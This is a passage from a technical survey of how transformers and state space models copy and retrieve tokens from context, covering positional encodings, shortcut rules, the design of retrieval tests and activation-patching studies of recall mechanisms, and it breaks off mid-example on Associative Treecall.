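A model may fail to copy by position because its architecture cannot represent the rule or because training does not find it. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* proves that no one-layer model can copy every binary string of up to five tokens, however wide it is, if its positional encoding depends only on distances between tokens, as rotary encodings do. The layer would have to look back by a distance that depends on the length of the source, and there is no earlier layer to work out that length.

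Two layers with rotary encodings are enough. In outline, the first layer works out where each token stands relative to the fixed markers around the source, and the second uses this to line up each output token with its source. The vectors can have a fixed length, but the weights have to grow for longer strings. If $\rho$ is the limit on the overall size of the weights, the construction copies strings up to a length of order

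$$\frac{\rho^2}{\log \rho}.$$

This is consistent with there being no C-RASP[pos] program for copying with repeats. A program has to work unchanged at every length, whereas any given set of weights in this construction works only up to some maximum length. Longer strings require larger weights, which a model doesn't need in order to fit short training strings.

Guo and colleagues proved a different limit, which applies to models that have no positional encoding or only certain simple distance penalties. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding a small amount to a large total can leave the total unchanged after rounding. In a long run of identical tokens, each new token adds the same amount to the sums inside attention, and eventually the sums stop changing. For a model with $D$ layers, $p$-bit numbers and no positional encoding, this happens after at most

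$$D \cdot 2^p$$

identical tokens. With six layers and 8-bit numbers, that is 1,536 tokens. From then on, the model makes exactly the same prediction however many more tokens it reads. If it correctly writes another b just before the end of the copy, it will go on writing b's for as long as it has room.

More width does not help, but the proof assumes that the computer adds the numbers one at a time from left to right. With exact arithmetic, attention could still carry information about the length of the run. The theorem also does not cover rotary encodings. Guo and colleagues found that small rotary models had trouble with long runs too, even within their training range, so rounding of this kind probably does not fully explain frontier models' errors.

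Attention maps show what a trained model does instead. The rotary model mentioned earlier mixed content matching with positional retrieval. It had two heads in its first layer and one in its second, and was trained on strings of up to 100 tokens. On a string of length 100 that it copied wrongly, the first layer attended partly to the markers between the source and the copy, which can reveal position. This is the positional part that broke down on longer strings. The first layer also attended to tokens at a fixed distance, as in the first step of content matching. The second layer attended to the correct source tokens but also, at regular intervals, to wrong ones nearby.

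The mixture would explain why both length and repetition cause errors. But the maps show only where the heads attend, not whether the output depends on that attention, so they don't prove that the two parts cause the two kinds of error.

### How much repetition the training data contain

The training data affect the balance between the two rules. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* describes small transformers trained on binary strings of up to 100 tokens. When 0 and 1 were equally likely throughout training, the models copied such strings perfectly but did badly on strings in which one digit was much more common. This suggests that they had learnt content matching, since unequal frequencies produce longer repeats. When the training strings ranged from 5% to 95% of one digit, the models copied every kind of string almost perfectly up to the training length. With standard positional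 encodings, none of them generalised to longer strings.

In *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers*, Friedman, Panigrahi and Chen (2024) varied repetition more systematically. They trained transformers to imitate ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that answers by reusing pieces of the user's sentence. For example, ELIZA answers "It seems like you hate me" with "What makes you think I hate you?", copying "hate". In their synthetic conversations, each word was one of 26 letters, and the pieces to copy could be up to 20 words long.

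A parameter $\alpha$ controlled the repetition. For each piece, Friedman and colleagues drew a new set of letter frequencies. With $\alpha = 100$ the 26 letters were about equally common, so few sequences occurred twice. With $\alpha = 0.01$ nearly all the probability usually went to one letter. They trained models at four levels of repetition and tested each one at other levels too:

| Training data | Result |
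|---|---|
| Little repetition ($\alpha = 100$) | Good on similar data, much worse on repetitive data |
| Moderate repetition ($\alpha = 0.1$) | Best overall generalisation |
| Extreme repetition ($\alpha = 0.01$) | Slow to learn, poor on less repetitive data |

To see which rule the models had learnt, Friedman and colleagues compared last-layer attention scores for two kinds of token: those in the wrong position whose preceding tokens matched the current context, and those in the right position whose preceding tokens did not match. Models trained with $\alpha$ of 1 or more gave higher scores to matching content once at least three tokens matched. Only the model trained with $\alpha = 0.1$ still gave higher scores to the right position at the longest match measured, and it also generalised best.

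This is good evidence that the amount of repetition affects which rule a model learns, because the architecture and the task stayed the same. But the difference was one of degree, since every model gave higher scores to longer matches, including the model that favoured position.

Friedman and colleagues do not explain why extreme repetition works badly, but the data suggest a reason. If a piece is nearly all one letter, a model can copy most of it by repeating that letter the right number of times, so it gets little practice at finding a particular token. In trigger-output copying, varied filler lengths weaken the positional shortcut. Repetition similarly weakens content matching here, but only if the strings still contain enough different tokens for position to matter.

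### Encodings that make position easier to use

Changing the positional encoding can make copying by position much easier to learn. The remedy in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* is 2D-RoPE, which treats text as a grid. Each line break starts a new row, and each token gets a row number and a column number. Half of each attention head's query and key vectors encodes the row, and the other half encodes the column. For the string at the start of this section, the grid would look like this after three copied tokens:

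| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 | Column 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy | 0 | 1 | 1 | ? | | | |

The model finds the next token one row up and one column to the right of the last token it wrote. This step is the same for every source length, so a single layer can perform it. Fixed text before the source or the copy changes the step by a constant amount. One-layer models trained on strings of up to 100 tokens copied perfectly at more than 1,000 times that length, and twelve-layer models did so at up to 100 times that length.

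The researchers also pretrained ordinary language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters with each encoding. They then fine-tuned them to copy binary strings with unequal frequencies, up to about 1,000 tokens long, and tested them on longer strings of the same kind:

| Model | Encoding | 1K tokens | 2K | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | Standard rotary | 99.6% | 26.8% | 0% | 0% |
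| 1.4 billion parameters | 2D-RoPE | 100% | 100% | 92.0% | 61.8% |
| 730 million, longer pretraining | Standard rotary | 99.6% | 29.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 730 million, longer pretraining | 2D-RoPE | 100% | 96.3% | 72.8% | 15.8% |

At the training length, the two encodings perform almost identically. The larger models with 2D-RoPE did about as well as the standard ones on common-sense questions, so the better copying came with no obvious loss of accuracy there. The smallest 2D-RoPE model, with 350 million parameters, scored one percentage point lower than its standard counterpart.

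2D-RoPE depends on the layout of the text. If a character other than a line break separates the source from the copy, both are in the same row and most of the advantage disappears. In this case, a variant that learns row and column numbers from the text still generalised to longer strings, but the researchers have not yet scaled it up to realistic pretraining. Copying a phrase from the middle of a line would also be harder, because the number of columns to move would depend on where the phrase began.

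Rotary encodings affect how much attention each token gets, but not the value vector it contributes, so if all the source tokens are identical, moving attention from one to another doesn't change the result. Guo and colleagues therefore rotated the values, so that the vector a head retrieves from a marker also encodes how far away the marker is. The rotations in the four first-layer heads repeat every 5, 7, 11 and 13 positions, so a token 100 places after the marker has remainders of 0, 2, 1 and 9. The second layer can then attend to the source token whose remainders correspond to the next position.

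Guo and colleagues trained two-layer models of this kind on strings of up to 2,000 letters. Every model copied every test string up to that length perfectly, including strings of one repeated letter. On those repeated-letter strings, six-layer models with standard encodings averaged less than 26% accuracy near the training limit. When Guo and colleagues moved the same rotations from the values to the queries and keys, accuracy at 2,000 letters fell from 100% to zero. On strings of one repeated letter, these altered models copied every letter and then failed to stop.

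Between about 2,000 and 5,000 letters, the models with rotated values still copied 98.0% of random strings and 99.8% of identical-letter strings perfectly. But the four clocks return to the same combination after $5 \times 7 \times 11 \times 13 = 5{,}005$ positions, so positions 100 and 5,105 have the same remainders. Accuracy on random strings dropped sharply just beyond 5,005 letters. Whether matching remainders is a right rule or a shortcut depends on whether the task allows strings longer than 5,000 letters.

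## What a test must rule out before a score shows the rule

An evaluator who tested the copying models with rotated values only up to their training length could have wrongly concluded that they would copy a string of any length. A high score supports a conclusion about the rule only together with several premises, which evaluators rarely spell out:

1. The model cannot be getting the answer from its weights.
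2. Nothing in the training prompts predicts the answer except the match that the task is about.
3. Where something else did predict the answer in training, the test breaks that link, and the right rule still gives the correct answer.
4. A model that fails the test has not learnt the rule.
5. The model uses the same rule on ordinary tasks.

Published experiments contain examples of each premise failing.

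### Keeping the answer out of the weights

Fresh pairings in every string are the standard control, but they protect only what the experimenter redraws.

Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, built a recall task in which each key leads to a moving point instead of a fixed value. A series starts from a random vector of five numbers, and a fixed rotation or reflection $U$ turns each vector into the next:

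$$x_{i+1} = U x_i.$$

A training string contains segments from up to 25 such series. A label opens each segment, and when a label returns, its series resumes where it stopped. The labels are fresh in every string, so the model can't memorize which label goes with which series. However, the series come from a fixed library of 40,000.

A predictor that uses only the context needs six vectors to work out $U$, so it must make some errors at the start of every series. Late in training, one of the larger models had a lower error on strings from the library than the best possible predictor of this kind, while its error on new series was rising. It could have done so only by remembering the library. Daniels and colleagues avoided the problem by testing on new series and using a copy of the model from before the overfitting began. The same comparison can be made on other tasks, where a model that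 beats the best score the context alone allows can be treated as using information stored in its weights.

Fresh pairings also don't stop a model from memorising the keys. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) point out in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* that if every string uses the same finite set of keys, a model can memorise the set and match only those keys. The model still takes the answer from the context, but part of its rule depends on a stored list, as in the one-layer models with a separate entry for each trigger.

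Their own task has no vocabulary. The context is a sequence of random vectors $e_1, \dots, e_T$, all drawn independently from the same Gaussian distribution. The experimenter secretly picks a position $t_0$ and makes the query $e$ resemble the vector there. The target $v$ depends on the vector that comes next:

$$e = C e_{t_0} + \xi, \qquad v = W_V\, e_{t_0+1} + \varepsilon,$$

where $C$ and $W_V$ are fixed matrices and $\xi$ and $\varepsilon$ are noise. In the simplest case, the query is a blurred copy of one earlier vector. Every key is new, so the model has no list to memorise.

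Gonon and colleagues tested whether the learnt mechanism depended on Gaussian vectors by freezing a trained model's internal layers and training only new input and output layers on images of handwritten characters. The model adapted quickly, which is good evidence that the frozen layers can match more than one kind of data. However, the new input layer could also have learnt to turn the images into vectors that suited the frozen layers.

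### Clues elsewhere in the prompt

If the queried key were always the only capital letter in the list, a model could return whatever followed the capital without looking at the query. Gonon and colleagues describe this problem in an earlier benchmark by Marion and colleagues, where the relevant vector had a different average from the rest, so a model could learn to spot it without comparing it with anything. In Gaussian Match-and-Copy, no vector stands out by itself and the match is equally likely to be at any position before the last, so a model can identify the match only by its resemblance to the query.

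Transformers trained on this task developed previous-token heads and induction heads at the same time as their error dropped. This happened in every model that solved the task, across models with 2 to 32 layers and contexts of up to 1,024 vectors. With easier solutions ruled out, the models apparently learnt to solve the task with the induction circuit.

A task this clean also leaves out some of the difficulties of retrieval. There is exactly one match, so the model never has to choose between the first and last occurrence of a key, and a perfect score doesn't show how it would handle repeated keys.

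Standard multi-query recall has a more obvious clue, because all the pairs come at the beginning of the string. You, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba*, trained a 130-million-parameter Mamba model on this layout and on two others, with the pairs at the end or scattered through the filler. They then tested each model on all three:

| Training layout | Test: pairs first | Test: pairs last | Test: pairs scattered |
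|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs first (standard) | 99.7% | 15.4% | 22.4% |
| Pairs last | 82.6% | 99.4% | 54.1% |
| Pairs scattered | 90.8% | 78.1% | 81.0% |

The model in the first row passes the standard test almost perfectly, but it seems to have learnt to look for the key among the early tokens. A reconstruction of how much weight it gave each position showed that the weight was still concentrated at the beginning after the pairs had moved.

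You et al. attribute the weakness partly to Mamba's fixed-size memory, and the table helps separate this from the effect of the layout. Scattered pairs are harder for Mamba, since even the model trained on them got only 81%, so difficulty may explain some of the drop from 99.7% to 22.4%. Pairs at the end are not harder. A model trained on them got 99.4%, so difficulty cannot explain the 15.4% score on that layout. Training a model on the changed layout shows how well the architecture can do there, and without that figure the two drops would look alike.

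They also gave the models strings in which one key occurred four times with different values. No single answer is correct here, but the choice shows which part of the list a model favours. The model trained with pairs first mostly returned values from the first quarter of the list, and the model trained with pairs last returned values from the final quarter.

An experimenter can search for such clues before training a model by writing down simple rules and scoring them on the training data. If "search only the first part of the string" always gives the right answer, the model could learn that rule instead. But the list of clues may be incomplete, and removing all the known ones from real text is often impossible, so experimenters usually fall back on testing the model with changed strings.

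### Breaking the rival rules and nothing else

A changed test must make the rival rule fail without also making the right rule fail. An experiment by You et al. misses the second requirement. They trained Mamba on values one token long and tested it on values two tokens long, where it scored 0%. They interpret this as another shortcut. But nothing in the training strings indicated that a value could have a second token, so a model with a perfect rule for finding keys could have failed too. When they trained on one-token keys with two-token values, the model scored at least 99.8% on one-token values, two-token values and even two-token keys. The 0% score is therefore weak evidence about how the first model searched.

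Daniels and colleagues had two candidate rules that both fit most of the data from their task. Under the label rule, the model finds the earlier segment with the same label and continues that series. Under the observation rule, it ignores the label, works out from the latest vector which series is under way, and applies that series' rotation. Both rules work from the second vector after a return onward, but only the label can help with the first.

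They changed the strings in three ways to see which rule the model followed:

| Change to the string | Label rule | Observation rule | What the trained model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The returning series gets another series' label | Every prediction follows the wrong series | Correct from the second vector on | First prediction wrong, later ones almost unaffected |
| All the series reach the same vector at the point of return | Every prediction correct | Second vector ambiguous, correct after that | First prediction correct, later ones much worse than usual |
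| The returning series gets a label not yet used | Model starts afresh, as for a new series | Correct from the second vector on | Correct from the second vector on at first, but much worse late in training |

Neither rule fits all three rows. The model used the label for its first prediction and mostly relied on the observed vectors afterwards, but late in training an unfamiliar label disturbed the later predictions too. When every series reached the same vector, only the label could guide the second prediction, and the model failed to use it. In strings with two series, its error on that prediction rose from about 0.01 to nearly 1, the error from always predicting zero. In a fourth test, Daniels and colleagues put a familiar label before a new series. From the second vector on, the model treated the series as new despite the label.

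Only the second row shows a mistake. Each string in it is valid under the task's rules, however unlikely it would be in training, and the label still determines every answer. In the first and third rows, the label contradicts the series that follows it, so the task definition does not determine a correct answer. These conflict tests show which cue the model follows.

The experiment also shows that an average score can hide a model's failure to use the labels. The test segments were ten vectors long, and only the first vector depended on the label. A model that ignored every label could still predict the other nine, so its average score would be fairly good. Scoring each position separately revealed the difference between performance on the first vector and on the rest.

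#### Counting how often the model takes the shortcut

Low accuracy on a changed test shows that something went wrong, but it does not identify the rule responsible. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (September 2026), Yang, Li and colleagues planted known shortcuts in the training data and counted how often the model followed them. Their task is arithmetic rather than pure retrieval, although the first shortcut below is to copy a number from the context. Small transformers evaluate nested expressions, keeping only the last digit of every result, and write out each intermediate step. A comparison model does the same work but sees only the current subproblem, so it cannot see the planted clue.

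In one construction, an inner expression has the value $z$, and the model has to compute $z^4 + y$ modulo 10. In training, $y$ is always $z - z^4$ modulo 10, so the fourth powers cancel and the answer is always $z$. If $z = 3$, then $z^4 = 81$ reduces to 1, $y$ is 2 and the answer is 3. The model can compute this or copy the 3 from its earlier working. In the test, $y$ no longer depends on $z$. If $z$ is 3 and $y$ is 6, the correct answer is 7, but copying still gives 3.

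Write $S(x)$ for the answer that the planted clue suggests for expression $x$. The shortcut rate over $n$ test expressions is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\{\text{model's answer to } x = S(x)\}.$$

The model that saw all its working got at least 99.7% right on expressions like those in training. On 300 changed expressions of each kind, the results were:

| Planted clue | Accuracy | Shortcut rate | Accuracy of the comparison model |
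|---|---|---|---|
| A value from a deep step | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| A number in a hidden intermediate step | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| Sum of the first three inner results | 10.3% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| Sum of the last three inner results | 1.0% | 79.7% | 99.7% |
| A sum of positions in the working | 14.7% | 69.7% | 97.0% |
| Whether the answer falls at an odd or even position | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

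In the first five rows the answer is a digit, so a model that guessed would match the planted clue about one time in ten. Rates of 70% to 99% are strong evidence that the model had learnt the planted rule or something close to it. The last row is weaker evidence because the answer is either true or false and the clue always points to the wrong one, so the shortcut rate is the same as the error rate.

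With the sum of the last three results, at least 19% of the answers were neither correct nor what the shortcut would give. The model may have been following the planted rule imperfectly, or following a different rule that usually agrees with it.

The comparison model is a check that the changed expressions are still solvable. Yang and colleagues also discarded some misleading constructions. In one kind, the training data did not determine which of two values to return, so even a model that couldn't see the clue could fail. In another, the visible part of the problem encoded the hidden value, so the comparison model could learn the shortcut too.

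#### Changing everything that should not matter

An experimenter can break only the rivals that come to mind. Yang and colleagues' theory suggests a broader test, based on what the right answer depends on. Let $\Pi(x)$ be the part of prompt $x$ that determines the answer. A model $f$ with the right rule satisfies

$$\Pi(x) = \Pi(x') \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(x').$$

In associative recall without repeated keys, the relevant part $\Pi(x)$ could be the query and the pair it refers to. "A 2 C 3 F 9 C", "F 4 B 7 D 1 C 3 C" and even "C 3 C" should then all give 3. Yang and colleagues proved that if a learner's rule is shorter to describe than any rule that uses only the relevant part, its answer to at least one training example changes when it sees that part alone. Removing the rest of the prompt is therefore a good test for shortcuts, even unknown ones.

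A model can pass the test and still be wrong on unfamiliar material. The guarantee covers subproblems that occurred in training, even in new surroundings, but not new subproblems. In a recall task, for example, a model that has memorised the list of keys would give the same answer however the experimenter rearranged the other pairs, but it would fail on the first new key.

### When failure is a training problem

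Researchers also interpret low scores, often to argue that one architecture can follow a rule and another can't. The narrow range of learning rates in which recurrent models succeed at recall makes such arguments risky. Okpekpe and Orvieto found the same sensitivity in whole-string copying, along with a second problem, the way a model spends its parameters:

| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Copying accuracy |
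|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (rotary encodings) | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

Even when two models have the same number of parameters, the result can depend on how the numbers were matched. A researcher who matched them by adding layers would have concluded that Mamba can hardly copy at all, while one who widened the layers would have found no difference from the transformer. The same caution applies to Gonon and colleagues' finding that state space models do much worse than transformers on Gaussian Match-and-Copy. They gave the architectures similar budgets for training and use, but similar budgets don't guarantee that each design was trained at the settings that suit it.

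A model that gets familiar strings right but changed strings wrong has learnt the wrong rule. If it does badly even on familiar strings, it has not learnt any rule that fits the data, and poor training settings may be the reason. To exclude such failures, Veitsman and colleagues counted only runs in which the training error had reached zero. More tuning might still lead a different run to the right rule, so the result applies to the trained model, not to everything its architecture could learn.

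A failure is also more informative if a specific change fixes it. In Okpekpe and Orvieto's experiments, one-layer transformers got about 2% on multi-query recall, and making them wider did not help. Adding a short convolution, which mixes each token with its neighbours before the attention step, raised accuracy to 99%. Applying it to only the key vectors or only the value vectors worked just as well. This fits the earlier finding that one layer is enough once each position includes information about the previous token. The one-layer transformers therefore failed because they lacked an ability, unlike the narrow Mamba models.

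One-layer Mamba reached 99% without any such addition, and still reached 98% after Okpekpe and Orvieto removed its usual convolution. Mamba's success didn't depend on the convolution that transformers lacked, so the two models that scored 99% probably did so by different mechanisms.

### From synthetic strings to ordinary tasks

Testing whether a model can look up digits is useful mainly if the model uses the same rule in other tasks. There is some evidence that it does, even in tasks that seem to need something more elaborate.

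In 2025, Park and colleagues arranged 16 unrelated words on a four-by-four grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B a long random walk between neighbouring words, such as "apple bird milk sand". After about 1,000 words, the model gave about 90% of its probability to valid next words, compared with about 20% if it had spread its probability evenly over all 16. The model's internal vectors for the words also came to form a grid when projected onto two dimensions. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had built a map and was using it to choose the next word.

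*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) gives a simpler explanation. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, the two are neighbours, so copying the word that came next always gives a valid step. Removing the 32 strongest induction heads reduced the score from about 0.90 to 0.40, and removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced it to 0.30. Removing 32 other heads at random left it at about 0.85.

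The grid of vectors may be a by-product of previous-token heads. These heads add part of the preceding word's vector to the current word's, and in a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbour. Arditi started with 16 random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. This single step produced the grid.

The explanation accounts convincingly for the score but only partly for the vectors, since the previous-token heads are active from the start and the grid appears only late in the walk. Even without its strongest induction heads, the model kept improving as the walk got longer, so other heads must contribute. A more direct test would use steps that the walk has taken in only one direction. If "bird" has followed "apple" but "apple" has never followed "bird", a model with a map could predict the step back to "apple", while an induction circuit would have no earlier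 example of that step to copy.

#### Tasks whose answer is not in the prompt

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads underlie much of in-context learning in general. If so, a score on a copying test would predict a great deal. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, examined this by training a model with less reason to copy. Their method, HAPAX, leaves the training text unchanged but gives the model no credit or blame for a token that it could predict by copying. With $x_j$ for the token at position $j$, these are the positions

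$$\{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}.$$

In a novel about the Dursleys, for instance, the second "the Dursleys" in the context would give no training signal for the name. The rule excluded 31.7% of the tokens.

A billion-parameter model trained this way, the HAPAX model, was 66% less accurate than an ordinary one at repeating random sequences. Losing training signal in general did not cause this drop. After 5,000 steps, a model with the same number of tokens excluded at random repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. Şahin and colleagues also found that, over the whole of training, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 attention heads became strong at matching earlier tokens, compared with one in the HAPAX model.

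They then tried 34 tasks whose answers the model must produce from its own knowledge, such as naming a country's capital after five examples. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the examples by chance. In a second version, they chose examples that never shared the correct answer:

| Average accuracy on 34 tasks | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
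| Standard examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Correct answer absent from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The HAPAX model lost little or nothing. The ordinary model did worse in the second row, which suggests that part of its standard score came from copying answers out of the examples. On three tasks about whole sentences, which test something other than retrieval, the ordinary model fell from 39.2% to 4.7%, so a clue in the prompt had inflated the scores there too.

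The main comparison used one training run of each kind, and the accuracies are low, so the HAPAX model's advantage in the second row is less certain than the finding that it kept these abilities. The model could also still copy to some extent. Even so, Şahin and colleagues have good evidence that copying and this kind of in-context learning can develop largely separately. On tasks whose answers were in the prompt, the HAPAX model did worse in all but one of the cases with a clear difference. So a retrieval score predicts performance on other retrieval tasks reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to what a model can work out from examples.

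#### A positional shortcut in school arithmetic

A model may also retrieve from the context in an ordinary task by a different rule from the one in the test. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, May 2026) studied how small language models get from their written working to a final answer when solving school mathematics problems. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had from one billion to slightly over two billion parameters.

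When the models wrote their own working, their final answer was the last number in it 96% to 97% of the time. This doesn't show that they copied that number, since correct working also ends with the answer. To distinguish copying from working out the answer, Liu took correct working and added a sentence that gave a wrong number as the answer. Qwen and Llama returned the wrong number in 87% to 95% of cases, but Gemma did so in only 12% to 19%.

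The models seem to have copied the last number that the text presented as an answer, rather than whatever number came last. When the final number stood alone, without words introducing it as an answer, Qwen copied it 45% of the time and Llama 26%. Following this rule nearly always gives the right number in ordinary working, just as picking the middle token always gives the right one when both stretches of filler are equally long.

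The shortcut also made a low score poor evidence that the models could not do the arithmetic. Given correct intermediate steps followed by a wrong final number, Qwen answered 7.6% of the problems correctly. This rose to 39.9% when Liu cut off the working before the answer appeared, so Qwen could do some of the calculations that it got wrong when it had a number to copy. Llama's score rose from 8.4% to 18.3%.

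Models with seven or eight billion parameters resisted the wrong number at least 70% of the time, and the order of the steps mattered much more in tasks other than arithmetic, so Liu's result doesn't extend to large models or to reasoning in general. But induction heads are common in language models of this size, and a model could pass a test of content matching and still show the behaviour Liu found.

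### A checklist for designing a test

1. Define the task fully. State which symbols, lengths and repeats it allows, and what the correct answer is in each case.
2. Redraw the pairings in every string, and draw new keys and values too if the rule should cover them. Compute the best score possible from the context alone.
3. Write down the rival rules and score each on the training data. Vary the data until they fail, or plan a test that breaks them.
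4. Choose test strings on which each rival gives a different answer from the right rule and, if possible, from the other rivals.
5. Train a second model on the changed kind of string to check that it is still solvable.
6. Score each output position separately. Count how many errors match each rival, how many would match by chance, and how many match none.
7. Tune the learning rate, width and depth for each architecture. Check the score on familiar strings before interpreting a failure on changed ones.
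8. Repeat the test on an ordinary task with its answer in the prompt, and move, remove or contradict that answer.

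## Finding the mechanism by intervening inside the model

Two models can pass every test on that checklist and still compute their answers differently. To find out how a model gets an answer, researchers change its activations while it runs and measure the effect on the output. The standard method is the interchange intervention, or activation patching, which replaces an activation with the one from the same place in a run on a different prompt. If the output changes, then it depends on information held at that place.

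### Corrupt the key, restore one activation

In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora and colleagues apply the method to associative recall in four steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt, such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", and save its activations. Suppose it gives the right answer, 3, a probability of 0.98.
2. Corrupt the key by replacing the first C, and run the model on "A 2 K 3 F 9 D 1 C". Nothing now links the query to the 3, so its probability drops, say to 0.03.
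3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one.
4. Measure the probability of 3 again. Suppose it is now 0.90.

The attribution score is the share of the lost probability that this one activation brings back:

$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{0.90 - 0.03}{0.98 - 0.03} \approx 0.92.$$

In a two-layer model, restoring a vector is most informative between the two layers. The two prompts differ in a single token, so before the first layer only the vector at that token differs. If restoring the vector at another position brings the answer back, the first layer must have carried information about the key to that position.

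| Position restored between the layers | What recovery implies |
|---|---|
| Key (the first C) | The second layer still has to do the retrieval, starting from the key |
| Value (the 3) | The first layer has recorded at the 3 that it came after a C, as in the induction circuit |
| Query (the last C) | The first layer has already found the answer, which Arora and colleagues call direct retrieval |

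### Seven architectures on one task

Arora and colleagues trained two-layer models from scratch on 100,032 strings, each with 32 pairs and one query, using a vocabulary of 8,192 items. They tested seven architectures, each with vectors of length 16 to 256 and a wide range of learning rates. The seven were attention; H3; Mamba; Hyena and BaseConv, which rely on convolutions; DeltaNet, a recurrent model that can replace what its memory holds under a key; and Based, whose first layer is a short convolution and whose second is linear attention, which takes less computation than standard attention and has a fixed-size memory.

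Attention answered every test question correctly once its vectors had at least 32 numbers. At their best sizes, Based got 99.1% right and Mamba 91.3%. DeltaNet scored slightly lower. H3 and Hyena failed, and Hyena got only about 30% right.

The successful models differed in where the interventions recovered the lost probability. In nearly every attention model, and in Based, restoring the value position recovered all of it. In Mamba and DeltaNet, recovery came from restoring the query position. The weaker recurrent and convolutional models showed a mix of recovery at the query and at the key, so some of them were leaving part of the retrieval to the second layer.

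Without positional encodings, attention's accuracy fell from 100% to 5.6%. This fits the induction account of attention, in which the first step is to look at the previous token.

### Induction inside a single layer

In the first version of the paper, from May 2025, Arora and colleagues concluded that Mamba does not use induction. In the revised version, from January 2026, they conclude that it does, but through its short convolutions and not its state space part.

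Mamba's short convolution normally has a width of four, so it mixes each token with the three before it. Arora and colleagues trained new models with widths of three, two and one, and others with no convolution. Mamba learnt the task at width two, where the convolution mixes each token with the one before it, but failed at width one, where it uses only the current token. Replacing the short convolution in Based with a long one also greatly reduced accuracy.

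This suggests that the convolution acts as the previous-token head. When the 3 reaches the state space part of the layer, its vector already contains information about the C before it, so the state can store the two together and return the 3 when C appears again. Both steps of induction then take place inside one Mamba layer, whereas in Based the layer boundary falls between them. An intervention at that boundary therefore comes after only the first step in Based, but after both steps in Mamba.

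The original measurement correctly showed that the answer had reached the query position by the end of the first layer. But recovery at the query shows only that the retrieval is over. In the first version, Arora and colleagues took it as evidence that no intermediate step had occurred, though they acknowledged that they had not intervened on the separate parts of a Mamba layer. A test with one-layer models supports the corrected account. Attention and Based could no longer do the task, while Mamba got 96.3%, slightly more than with two layers.

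Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, reached the same conclusion from the weights. They simplified Mamba to a single linear layer without gates. In their account, the convolution joins each token to its predecessor, and the state adds up one product for every key vector $k_n$ and value vector $v_n$. Multiplying the state $H$ by the query vector $q$ gives

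$$Hq = \sum_n v_n\,(k_n^\top q).$$

If $q$ matches one key and is nearly at right angles to the others, the output is the value paired with that key, plus some noise. The trained weights had almost exactly this structure. The state looked random, but when Koren and colleagues projected it back onto the vocabulary, they recovered the table of pairs from the prompt. A layer with only a state space part and a width-two convolution recalled almost perfectly, but it failed completely without the convolution.

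The noise also sets a limit on how much such a model can recall. With $N_f$ pairs, a vocabulary of $V$, a state size of $N$ and vectors of length $D$, the predicted accuracy for a single query is

$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{N_f + N}} - \sqrt{2\ln V}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. For 16 pairs, a vocabulary of 1,024 and a state size of 16, this gives about 61% with vectors of length 32 and 97% with vectors of length 64. Trained models followed the curve closely, and the full Mamba architecture did somewhat better than the formula.

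### The dispute over the convolution

The main evidence against this account is that Okpekpe and Orvieto's one-layer Mamba still reached 98% accuracy after they removed its convolution. Accuracy was also 98% when they removed the gating and, separately, when they replaced the whole Mamba block with its bare state space part followed by a feed-forward network. They therefore attributed the ability to the state space part. This argument by elimination leaves open how that part would link neighbouring tokens.

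Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, tested whether better tuning removes the benefit of the convolution. They fixed the memory at 1,024 numbers and switched the convolution on and off in small one-layer models with 32 pairs to recall. At a shared learning rate, the convolution raised accuracy from 52% to 98% in a gated version of DeltaNet and from 15% to 59% in Mamba-2. Tuning closed much of the gap for the gated DeltaNet, which then reached 87% without the convolution and 99.9% with it. Mamba-2 without the convolution did not exceed 17% at any of the three learning rates they tried.

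So Okpekpe and Orvieto's objection holds for only one of the two families of models, at least when memory is limited. With vectors of length 128, every design that Boesch and Wee tested solved every setting, which may partly explain why the earlier experiments disagreed. Retraining a Mamba without its convolution is also weak evidence about how much the original model uses it, because the original may rely on it heavily even if the retrained model can find a different solution.

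### Associative Treecall

In ordinary associative recall, the value is always right next to its key, so a convolution of width two is enough to link them. Arora and colleagues designed Associative Treecall so that the two are not always adjacent. A probabilistic grammar, a set of rules for expanding symbols into strings of other symbols, generates each string. The last symbol that a rule produces is the parent of the others. A divider and one of the string's symbols follow the string, and the model has to name that symbol's parent.

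For example, suppose the grammar has these rules:

- S becomes P e Q h
- P becomes a b d
- Q becomes f g

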